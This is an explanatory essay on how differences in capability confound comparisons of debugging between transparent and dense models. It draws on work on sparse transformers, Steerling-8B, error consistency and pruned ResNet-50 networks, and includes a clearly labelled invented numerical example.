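# Capability gaps as a confound when transparent and dense models are compared on debugging

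## Why does a difference in capability distort a comparison of debugging?

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and training produces a very large set of numbers that few people can read. Most networks in use are dense models, which developers train without regard to readability and analyse, if at all, only after training. A transparent model is designed or trained under a constraint that lets people read its internal parts directly. Such models might be easier to debug, and researchers can test this by giving people a model of each kind and counting how many defects they find or repair. Because of this constraint, however, transparent models tend to be smaller, less accurate or more expensive to train than the dense models they are compared with. The two therefore differ in capability as well as readability, and either difference could produce a gap in the debugging scores.

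An image classifier can be dense or transparent. ResNet-50, a widely used network for recognising photographs, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers called features. Its last layer, the decision layer, scores each class, such as "quill" or "snorkel", by taking a weighted sum of the features. In the ordinary dense version, each class uses all 2,048. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features but refitted the decision layer with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. They found that the classifier stayed nearly as accurate with 20 to 30 features per class. Someone investigating why the network labelled a picture "quill" can go through those few features one at a time and look at the pictures that activate each one.

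Language models can also be built to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current chatbots) on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For simple behaviours, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they could isolate and fully diagram the circuit, the small set of components sufficient to reproduce the behaviour. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a model whose predictions pass through a layer of named, human-understandable concepts. Interpretation of a dense model has to start after training, and the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of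 Large Language Models* (2026) considers it a basic limit of such methods that they rely on outside approximations rather than the model's own computation.

### Bugs, errors and what the experiments count

A bug is a systematic defect in what a model has learned, such as reliance on a misleading cue, while an error is a single wrong output. A model can have a serious bug and make hardly any errors. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs on pictures in which every bird stood against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then told skies from forests with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals. It had learned the backgrounds, and it would score very well on any test set with the same backgrounds. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model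 Debugging*, describe such models as "right for the wrong reasons" and point out that the usual accuracy figures miss the defect. They produced one by deleting every negative review that contained the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. The resulting model did no better than chance on test sentences with that word, but those sentences made up less than 3.3% of the data.

Errors can also occur without a bug. A photograph may be too blurred to classify, or a language model that picks its words partly at random may pick a wrong one by chance. When there is a bug, it may cause errors on only some inputs. Gao and colleagues read one circuit and found that their model estimated how deeply a Python list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, though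 the problem did not appear on short lists. Dense models of similar capability failed in the same way.

In bug-finding experiments, people inspect a model to identify a bug or the cause of an error. Idahl and colleagues list several set-ups from earlier work. Participants may have to say what is wrong with a model's reasons and whether they would trust it, or pick the sound model out of two with similar accuracy. They may instead look for deliberately mislabelled training examples, or suggest improvements, after which the experimenter measures how much the model's performance improves. Other experiments start from errors. Wong and colleagues found that setting one feature to zero corrected over 30% of the misclassifications by their sparse decision layer. They then showed such images to annotators who knew neither the true class nor the predicted one, and in about 70% of cases the annotators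 agreed that the pattern behind that feature was present in the image.

Editing experiments also test the repair, in which someone changes a trained model to correct a chosen behaviour and has to leave the rest intact. In *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), experts edited a short list of named factors with weights, which the system had extracted from a language model's judgements about, for example, loan applications. They could delete a factor they thought irrelevant or add a missing one. Their changes corrected 38 of 100 wrong decisions, compared with 12 when the same language model received equivalent advice in ordinary words.

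Many other comparisons of transparent and dense models measure something other than the number of bugs found. At similar pretraining loss (the average penalty for a language model's next-token predictions, where lower is better), Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in the sparse model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a higher interpretability score for single neurons in a sparse model than in a dense model of equal loss. A small circuit or a well-described neuron may well help somebody find a bug, but neither result measures that.

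### How capability gets into the score

A confound is a second difference between the compared groups that could produce the observed result by itself. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, came across one in a neighbouring field. They asked whether training a language model on a narrow diet, such as insecure code, makes it contradict itself when it answers the same question repeatedly. It did, but the two models that contradicted themselves most had also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics. The narrow training may have caused the contradictions directly, or it may have made the models generally worse, with the contradictions following from that. Graham and colleagues name this as a possible confound. (It cannot be the whole story, since other models in the study kept their mathematics scores and still contradicted themselves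 more than the untouched ones.)

A transparent model can use only a few of its connections, so it usually learns less than a dense model. This difference in capability affects which bugs each model has. Both the capability and the bugs would affect the debugging score even if nobody looked inside either model.

Capability directly affects how people inspect a model. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to judge whether various dog-breed classifiers were fit for sale, using heat maps of the parts of each image that had influenced the answer. Participants relied mainly on the predictions and much less on the heat maps. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes user studies with error rates between 3% and 60%, and found that the error rate changed how people perceived the system, most of all how much they trusted it. People may therefore flag a model as defective sooner if it is visibly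 wrong more often, whatever its internals look like.

The rest of the distortion takes three routes.

Models that differ in capability may also learn different bugs. A weak model may rely on a crude cue that a stronger one no longer uses, while the stronger one may have a bug that requires a skill the weak one lacks. An error analysis by He and colleagues held the transparent design fixed and changed only the size of the underlying language model. Misreading the facts of the case accounted for 58% of the errors with a 4-billion-parameter model and 32% with a 32-billion-parameter model. One sentence described an executive who dismissed a proposal without reading the data. The smaller model took it as a sign of thorough evaluation, apparently because it contained the words "proposal" and "data". The share of errors due to the way the system combines its factors rose with model size, from 27%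 to 43%.

When an experiment starts from each model's errors, the inspector examines different inputs for each model, because two models of unequal accuracy cannot get exactly the same inputs wrong. It is less clear how much the two sets differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more correlated as capability rises, so weak models may fail in ways of their own. However, *CritICL* (2026) finds failure modes that stay consistent across model sizes, perhaps because models in one family share much of their design and training. Gao and colleagues also observe that largely the same tokens are hard for their sparse and dense models.

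Different defects need different repairs, some easier than others. An expert can quickly delete an irrelevant factor from a loan decision, but no change to the weights will teach the underlying language model to read a negated sentence. The choice of test cases also affects the comparison. The 100 decisions in the editing study were all errors of the transparent system, so the set contained no case that the transparent system got right and the prompted language model got wrong.

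### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, but they rest on the realistic assumption that some errors are easier to explain than others. *Tools Fail* (2024), a study of how language models detect faulty calculator outputs, suggests that people, like models, may notice a blatant mistake but miss a subtle one.

Suppose a dense model and a transparent model each process 1,000 inputs. The dense model makes 100 errors, 20 simple and 80 subtle. The transparent model is weaker and makes 200 errors, 120 simple and 80 subtle. An inspector tries to explain every error. For each model, she succeeds with 70% of the simple errors and 20% of the subtle ones, so transparency doesn't help her.

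| Invented figures | Dense model | Transparent model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 1,000 inputs | 100 | 200 |
| Simple errors explained | 14 of 20 | 84 of 120 |
| Subtle errors explained | 16 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| All errors explained | 30 | 100 |
| Debugging score | 30% | 50% |

The transparent model wins by 20 percentage points only because a larger share of its errors are simple. If *s* is that share, the score is 0.7*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), or 0.2 + 0.5*s*, which has no term for transparency. The share is 0.2 for the dense model and 0.6 for the transparent one, so they score 30% and 50%. An experimenter who reported simple and subtle errors separately would get the same results for both models, 70% on simple errors and 20% on subtle ones.

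The distortion can even hide cases where transparency makes debugging harder. Suppose the transparent model's internals confuse the inspector a little, and she explains only 60% of its simple errors and 15% of its subtle ones. She then explains 72 + 12 = 84 of 200 errors, or 42%, and the transparent model still scores well above the dense one.

A capability gap can also make the weaker model look worse. If the transparent model's 200 errors in the invented example were instead 20 simple ones, 80 subtle ones and 100 that are noise, with no identifiable cause, the inspector would explain 14 + 16 = 30 of them, the same number as for the dense model. The transparent model would then score 15% against the dense model's 30%, and transparency would appear to hinder debugging.

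Researchers disagree about whether a weak model's errors could plausibly be mostly random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked language models the same questions many times and split the errors into a systematic part, where a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and a random part, where its answers vary. As models grew, the random share of the error fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data and object to this measure. Because it divides the random part by the total error, it can rise merely because a model gets more answers right. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores the maximum of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. On four other measures, including how often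 two answers to the same question disagree, the largest model in each of three families varied less than the smallest, even on hard questions.

That criticism looks right, and it favours the noisy version of the example, at least for language models that sample their answers. An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time, so "noise" there would have to mean errors with no common cause. The criticism also applies to debugging scores. If a score is a percentage of a model's own errors, a change in accuracy alone can change it, because the number of errors is the denominator.

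### Which model to use, and what transparency adds

Whether the capability gap is a confound depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital choosing between two finished classifiers gets each model's accuracy and readability together, so the gap is a relevant difference rather than a confound. The hospital should still be wary of the percentages, because in the first version of the invented example the transparent model has the better score even though it makes twice as many errors as the dense model and leaves 100 unexplained, compared with 70.

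A researcher may instead want to know what transparency contributes by itself, perhaps to decide whether better transparent models are worth building. A capability gap is then a confound, because it can raise or lower the debugging score even if readability has no effect. The two aims call for different estimands (the exact quantities to be estimated), so an experiment that is useful to the hospital may be of little use to the researcher.

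Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) isolated transparency in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments using a simple linear formula. Some participants saw the formula's coefficients and others saw a black box, but everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. People who saw the coefficients of a formula with two inputs were better at guessing its predictions. In the first experiment, however, people who saw coefficients were less likely to correct the formula's large mistakes on odd apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This disadvantage essentially disappeared when a note drew attention to the odd layouts, which suggests that the extra numbers had distracted people.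 The design works because showing a formula's coefficients does not change its predictions. But training a neural network under a constraint produces a different network, with different predictions and usually different accuracy.

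## How large is the capability gap today?

The size of the gap depends on which part of a model its developers make transparent and on what they hold equal in the comparison. They can give a transparent and a dense model the same resources (parameters, training data or compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations) and measure how much worse the transparent one performs. They can also train both to the same loss and measure how much more of these resources the transparent one needs. The same pair of models can look close in loss but far apart in compute, because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the dense models that Madsen and colleagues trained, the loss was proportional to *C*^−0.060, where *C* is the compute. At that rate, cutting the loss by 5% takes about 2.4 times the compute, and cutting it by 10% takes almost 6 times.

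### Sparse weights

Weight-sparse transformers are the least efficient of the transparent language models described so far. Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and train it with a standard optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. After each training step they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep fewer weights as training goes on, ending with about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimiser still computes an update for every weight, including those at zero, so a lost connection can return if it becomes useful. They also limit the signals inside the network, though less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

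A sparse, transparent model needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and to run than a dense model of comparable capability. This is partly because the chips that run neural networks multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little work. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks of this kind will probably never come close to dense ones in efficiency. Other inefficiencies look easier to fix, such as the many neurons that stop responding to any input during training.

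When the total number of parameters is fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss, so developers have to trade one against the other. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both lower loss and smaller circuits, because training can choose from more possible connections. But Gao and colleagues have found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope for a series of weight-sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Even if they succeed, those models would be several generations behind current ones.

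### Sparse activity

A less drastic option is to leave the weights alone and limit how many neurons may be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* does this in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each word separately. Each of these layers computes a value for every neuron, keeps the *K* largest and sets the rest to zero. The experiment covers 35 small five-layer models, one for each combination of seven widths and five settings of *K* (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). All were trained on the same simple children's stories, in the same order and for the same number of steps. The wider models used more compute because they do more work at each step.

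A simple formula fits the final losses well:

*L* = *c* · *M*^−0.038 · *K*^−0.015

Here *L* is the loss, *c* is a constant of about 1.7, and *M* is the width multiplier, so a layer has 256 × *M* neurons. Suppose a developer tightens the limit from *K* = 64 to *K* = 8, an eightfold cut. At the same width, the loss rises by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3%. To cancel the increase, *M*^0.038 has to grow by the same factor, so the layers must become 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, times as wide.

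That figure compares two sparse models. The gap between a sparse model and a dense one is larger. The main sparse model, with *K* = 8, needs feed-forward layers eight times as wide as a dense model's to reach the same loss, with 8,192 neurons per layer instead of 1,024.

*Sparse Transformer* treats this extra width as practical because mixture-of-experts models already widen their layers 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in compute. The analogy is imperfect because a mixture-of-experts model picks a few large blocks of neurons and skips the rest, whereas a layer that keeps the eight largest values has to compute all 8,192 to find them. Extra width also stops helping at some point, since nearly 23% of the neurons were practically never active at the greatest width and *K* = 8. The formula comes from tiny models, one random seed and very easy text, so extending it to large language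 models would be a guess.

An eightfold increase in width is still modest compared with 100 to 1,000 times the compute, though width and compute are different quantities. The sparse-activity model is also less transparent, because its neurons are easier to read but the weights that connect them remain dense, as does the attention mechanism that moves information between words.

### Predictions that pass through concepts

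A concept bottleneck model estimates how strongly each concept on a human-readable list is present in the input, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. A bird classifier of this kind might use beak shape and wing colour. If two species differ only in leg colour and the list has no entry for it, the classifier cannot tell them apart, however long it trains. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* gives this discarded information as the reason strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy. Hybrid designs limit the loss by adding a side channel that carries other information to the final step, but people have no labels for that information.

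Steerling-8B is a hybrid of this sort. Its developer, the company Guide Labs, placed a concept module between the transformer and the last layer, which scores every candidate word. The module takes the vector *h* in which the transformer summarises the context and splits it into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The part *k* is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, *u* is a similar sum for about 101,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and *ε* is the remainder, so the three parts always add up to the original vector. Because the last layer only multiplies and adds, each word's score splits exactly into a contribution from each part. During training, Guide Labs sometimes drops *ε* at random, which pushes the model to rely on the concepts.

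The remainder, *ε*, matters for capability. In a trial with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues removed it, which left the model with only its concepts. The loss was worse throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. They kept the remainder in the full-size model. After that model's main training, the remainder supplied about 15% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score, and part of the other 85% came from the unlabelled concepts. The small gap reported for Steerling-8B therefore applies to this looser form of transparency.

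The module makes up about 4% of the model's 8 billion parameters, though this share is a poor measure of lost capability. The share is larger in smaller models because the list of concepts stays the same length at every model size. In the smallest model in the scaling tests, which has a transformer of around 10 million parameters, the module accounts for 89% of the total.

### What is the "fixed offset" an offset of?

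Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of small language model, each with and without the concept module. One was autoregressive, which means it predicts the next word from the words before it. The other was a diffusion model, which fills in masked words and is the type that Steerling-8B uses. The data and the transformer were the same within each pair. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable at that budget. They then fitted a power law, *L* = *a* · *C*^*α*, to the four estimates. From this they conclude that the concept module causes "a small, fixed offset" rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

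The offset is in the exponents of the fitted laws. Adding the module moves *α* from −0.060 to −0.070 for the autoregressive models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models. A constant shift in the exponent makes the gap in loss change with compute, *C*. For the autoregressive pair, the loss with the module divided by the loss without it is proportional to *C*^−0.010, so the ratio falls by about 2% each time compute grows tenfold. For the diffusion pair, it falls by about 4%. Taken literally, the fits imply that the concept models will catch up with their dense counterparts and eventually overtake them. Madsen and colleagues at one point restate the result as at most a fixed offset on validation loss (the loss on text held back from training), but the fits don't show that.

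The fits don't show a reliably shrinking gap either. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the steeper slope is partly an artefact. The smallest concept models spend most of their parameters on the concept list, so their loss is unusually high for their size, which makes the fitted curve steeper. The fits also estimate how much loss would remain with unlimited compute. For the autoregressive pair, the estimates are 1.19 with the module and 1.86 without it. That would eventually make the transparent model much better, but the 90% intervals overlap.

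The data also cover a limited range. The dense models were trained on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 17, while Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²², or 760 times the largest of those budgets. The fit to the small concept models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against a measured 2.72. This is a useful check on forecasts for concept models, but it doesn't show how a dense counterpart of Steerling-8B would have done. There is no sign that the gap widens over the range tested, but there is too little evidence to establish that it stays constant beyond that range.

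Guide Labs compared the full-size Steerling-8B with six open models from other laboratories, each trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Madsen and colleagues report that its average score is within about 10% of the average for these peers. Across the seven tests they used, Steerling-8B averages 51.6, about 11% below the peer average of 57.8. The individual peers range from 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. The gap was larger after all the models were trained further to follow instructions. On a different set of six tests, Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6, 26% below the average of 45.4 for five peers.

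Only the number of parameters is roughly equal in these comparisons. The peers were trained with more compute and on different data, and most of them are autoregressive. The averages therefore combine the effect of transparency with that of every other difference between the models, and Steerling-8B's smaller training compute probably makes transparency look more harmful to performance than it is. The peers are also fairly old, so the figures don't measure the gap between Steerling-8B and the strongest models of 2026. Guide Labs itself made all the measurements of Steerling-8B and has an obvious interest in a small gap, so outside replication would be valuable.

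### Is the trade-off a myth?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without testing for it. In her view, many developers never try to build an accurate transparent model because they assume none exists, and companies profit from selling black boxes that nobody needs. She thinks that for important decisions, developers should instead assume an equally accurate transparent model exists until somebody shows otherwise.

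Her best evidence comes from tabular data, where each case is a row of facts such as age, income and past debts. In 2018 she and her team at Duke University entered a competition whose contestants had to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. The team found less than a 1% difference in accuracy between deep networks and classical linear methods, and it submitted a transparent model instead. Another example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. A short set of rules predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. In one Florida county, these rules were as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system.

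There is a theoretical reason to expect some transparent models to match dense ones. For many problems, a large number of different models come very close to the best achievable accuracy. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. Madsen and colleagues cite work which found that these sets are large in practice and contain models with quite different structures. A large set may well include a readable model. But transparent networks of a given design are a subset of all networks of that design, so on the training data the best transparent network can at most equal the best network overall. On new data it may do better, because the constraint can stop it from memorising noise, but neither matching nor beating a dense model is guaranteed.

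Transparent models for tables have also become more flexible. A generalised additive model computes

*F*(*x*) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

where each *f* is a curve that shows how one column affects the prediction. A person can plot the curve for age and see where the risk rises. Explainable boosting machines learn such curves, along with a few for pairs of columns, and capture much that a straight line would miss.

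Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. They included no black box, so their results can't show how large the accuracy gap is, but they do show how the choice of transparent model could distort a measurement of it. On tasks that involved predicting a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) led a fairly stable ranking. An experimenter who used a plain linear model to represent all transparent models would therefore tend to overstate the gap. On classification tasks, the ranking depended on the dataset. The "interpretability tax" that Billa and colleagues report is extra training time, which was much greater for methods that search for very sparse models. They cite a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues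 as strong evidence against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

Rudin extends her claim to images. Prototype classifiers justify a label by comparing parts of a new image with typical parts of training images, and she holds that such constraints have not reduced accuracy. This is compatible with the accuracy lost by strict concept bottlenecks, because prototype classifiers learn their reference examples from the data and don't need anyone to list concepts such as leg colour in advance. The sparse decision layer of Wong and colleagues, which reduced accuracy only slightly, also fits her view, although the network that supplies its features remains opaque.

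The evidence against her is strongest where the inputs have no predefined meaning or the task is very broad. A column marked "age" is already a concept, whereas a language model has to build its concepts from raw text. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace fixed weights with curves that people can plot, much as additive models do. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* cites work in which these networks often trained less stably and performed worse than standard networks as the models or the number of inputs grew. The compute needed for sparse weights and the harm from removing Steerling-8B's remainder also count against her.

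Rudin is probably right about many tabular datasets, and her examples are a good reason to distrust any comparison that makes no serious attempt at a transparent model. But they don't carry over to language models. Researchers have spent far less effort on transparent language models than on dense ones, which might affect how large the gap becomes, but a debugging experiment is affected by the gap between the models people can use now.

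### What an average score hides

An average can be the same for two models with very different strengths. Among the six peers, LLaDA 8B is the closest to Steerling-8B in type, since it is also a diffusion model of the same nominal size. These are the scores that Madsen and colleagues list for the two models before instruction training, in per cent:

| Test | Steerling-8B | LLaDA 8B | Difference |
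|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.3 | 45.9 | +6.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75.9 | 73.6 | +2.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 70.3 | 70.5 | −0.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 64.2 | 74.8 | −10.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 46.4 | 65.9 | −19.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 8.0 | 31.4 | −23.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 44.4 | 70.3 | −25.9 |
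| Average | 51.6 | 61.8 | −10.2 |

Steerling-8B, the transparent model, matches or beats its peers on three tests and is far behind them on three others. The measured gap also depends on which tests are included. The comparison leaves out programming, where Steerling-8B solved only 8.5% of the problems in one standard test and 11% in another.

Much of this unevenness has little to do with transparency. Madsen and colleagues attribute the weakness in mathematics and programming to the training data, less than a tenth of which covered these subjects. A shorter second phase of training with more of both raised the GSM8K score from 14% to 44% with the concept module still in place. They attribute the poor MMLU score partly to a training schedule that hid too many words at a time. A dense model trained on the same data and schedule would probably have had similar weaknesses.

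Pretraining loss is also an average, so a drop in benchmark performance may not show up in it. During the main training run of Steerling-8B, validation loss levelled off in the second half, but the MMLU score kept falling over the final third and ended roughly a quarter below its peak.

The capability gap that matters for a debugging experiment is the one on the task used to collect the errors. On 100 GSM8K questions, an experimenter can expect about 56 errors from Steerling-8B and 30 from LLaDA, but on 100 HellaSwag questions she can expect about 30 from each.

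## Do the two models learn different bugs and fail on different inputs?

Accuracy measures only how many questions a model gets wrong. On 100 GSM8K questions, Steerling-8B misses about 56 and LLaDA misses 30, and those 56 could include all of LLaDA's 30 or none of them. If the two models failed independently, they would have about 17 missed questions in common (0.56 × 0.30 × 100). So someone inspecting both models' errors may see many of the same questions twice, or two sets with no questions in common.

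Two models with the same bug should tend to fail on the same inputs, so little overlap between their failures suggests that their bugs differ.

### Measuring how many errors two models share

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency. It starts from the observed agreement, the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong. Some agreement arises by chance, and accurate models have more of it. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of inputs, while two that are right half the time agree on only 50%. If the accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the agreement expected by chance is

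expected = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The first term is the probability that both models are right and the second the probability that both are wrong. Error consistency, written *κ* (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

*κ* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

It is 1 when the models are right and wrong on the same inputs, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

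Suppose two models each get 80% of 1,000 inputs right, and they are both right or both wrong on 800 inputs. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so *κ* = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. Exactly one model is wrong on each of the other 200 inputs, and since the accuracies are equal, each model is wrong on 100 of them. Each model makes 200 errors in total, so they share 100, whereas independent models would share 40. Each model still makes half of its errors on inputs the other gets right.

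With a capability gap, *κ* can't reach 1 at all. In the earlier invented example, the dense model made 100 errors on 1,000 inputs and the transparent model 200, which gives an expected agreement of 0.74. The overlap could then range as follows:

| Invented figures | Shared errors | Dense model only | Transparent model only | *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20 | 80 | 180 | 0 |
| Partial overlap | 60 | 40 | 140 | 0.31 |
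| Greatest possible overlap | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the transparent model fails on every input that the dense model fails on, but *κ* is only 0.62 because the transparent model also fails on 100 others. A moderate *κ* between unequal models can therefore mean that they fail on different inputs, or only that one fails more often. Reporting the three counts along with *κ* lets readers tell these cases apart.

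A high *κ* doesn't prove that two models work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the analogy of two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same output. Two models could likewise make the same error because of different bugs, and one bug might be much easier for an inspector to find than the other. Measuring *κ* also requires enough inputs on which both models do better than guessing but worse than perfectly. With 160 images, *κ* can differ from zero by chance, so Geirhos and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments with independent models to find out by how much.

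They applied the measure to sixteen image classifiers, all trained on the same collection of photographs. The classifiers had quite different designs but tended to fail on the same pictures. The highest *κ*, 0.793, was between a network with 121 layers and one with 18, on pictures reduced to line drawings. In all three experiments with altered pictures, two networks typically agreed more closely than two people did. The classifiers were all dense, so the result doesn't show what a transparency constraint would do. It does suggest that models with very different architectures can make similar errors when they are trained on the same data.

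Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives. If one network labels a photograph of a quill "snorkel" and another labels it "paddle", they count as agreeing, though they may well have different bugs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a newer measure for multiple-choice questions, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so near-certainty and a near-tie no longer look alike. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds the products. The sum is the chance that both would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions replaces the observed agreement. If every question has *m* options, the expected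 agreement becomes

expected = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) / (*m* − 1)

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The division by *m* − 1 is there because two wrong models coincide by chance only if they also choose the same wrong option.

In the earlier example, two models had 80% accuracy and 100 shared errors. If there are four options and both models are always certain of their answers, CAPA is 0.42 when they choose the same wrong option in all 100 cases, and 0.13 when they choose different wrong options every time. Error consistency is 0.375 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference, which is useful to know when looking for shared bugs.

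The earlier finding that mistakes become more similar as capability rises comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which uses CAPA to compare 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions. The paper sorts the models into five groups by accuracy and compares each model with others in its group, leaving out those from the same developer. A preliminary analysis suggests that harder questions are not the main reason for the trend, and that switching from transformers to Mamba, a different type of language model, may not be enough to make errors more varied. These comparisons are between models of roughly equal accuracy, but a debugging experiment often pairs a weak transparent model with a stronger dense one. For unequal pairs, the paper predicts less similarity, even after the correction for chance.

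### What happens to errors when a network becomes sparse

Engineers often prune image classifiers, setting the smallest weights to zero to save memory and computation. This procedure is close to the one that produces weight-sparse transformers, so pruned networks offer some evidence of how sparsity affects errors, even though they can be as hard to read as any other network.

The best-known experiment is by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and removed between 30% and 90% of its weights during training. Because two training runs never produce quite the same network, they trained 30 networks for each setting and compared the sets.

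They compared the pruned and unpruned sets of networks by image and by class. They counted each of about 50,000 test images as changed if the two sets had different most common labels for it. For each class, they subtracted overall accuracy from accuracy on that class, then tested whether this difference had shifted by more than the variation between training runs would explain, at the usual 5% significance level. A class therefore doesn't count as shifted if its accuracy falls by the same amount as the average.

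| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes significantly shifted | Images with a changed favourite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that similar overall accuracy can hide large differences on particular classes and images. When they remove half of the weights, overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, but accuracy on 170 classes changes significantly.

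The second row of the table is a good check on this conclusion. The float16 format stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, which rounds the numbers slightly and barely lowers accuracy. Yet the favourite label changes for 2,019 images, more than when 30% of the weights are removed. Rounding is probably not the main cause. Hooker and colleagues describe training a separate set of networks for each compression method, so the float16 networks also differ from the ordinary ones in their random starting weights. A second set of ordinary dense networks might well change the favourite label on nearly as many images, wherever two labels were almost tied.

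About 2,000 changed images is therefore the noise floor, the amount of change to expect even if sparsity has no effect. Removing half of the weights changes only 174 more images than the 16-bit conversion does, which is weak evidence that sparsity matters. Removing 90% changes about 2.5 times as many, which is hard to dismiss as noise. In the class results, with 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold, about 50 classes would pass the test by chance. The figures of 58 and 68 are close to that, but 170 is well above it. A class average can probably pick up a small loss spread over many images and training runs, even when the most common predicted label changes for few images.

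The effect is clearer for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that the networks sorted by whether the hair was blond. Converting the networks to 8-bit numbers changed the label they chose most often for 404 or 414 of about 20,000 images, depending on the method, while removing 90% of the weights changed it for 3,229. Removing the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 94.07%, or by about 130 images. With two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so the corrections and new errors must have nearly cancelled out.

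Even the large effects can't be attributed to sparsity alone, because the most heavily pruned networks are also less accurate. Subtracting the overall accuracy removes only part of this difference. A less accurate dense network would probably lose little on easy classes and more on difficult ones, so many of its classes would also shift relative to the average. To find out how many of the 637 shifted classes are due to sparsity, one would have to compare the pruned networks with dense networks that also score 72.6%.

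The changed images are also unusual. The unpruned networks correctly classify only about 40% of the images changed by the heaviest pruning, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to look at 1,230 images without telling them which had changed. The participants found a wrong or inadequate official label on 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others. They saw several objects in 59% of the changed images and 40% of the others. They were about five times as likely to judge that a changed image required choosing between very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab.

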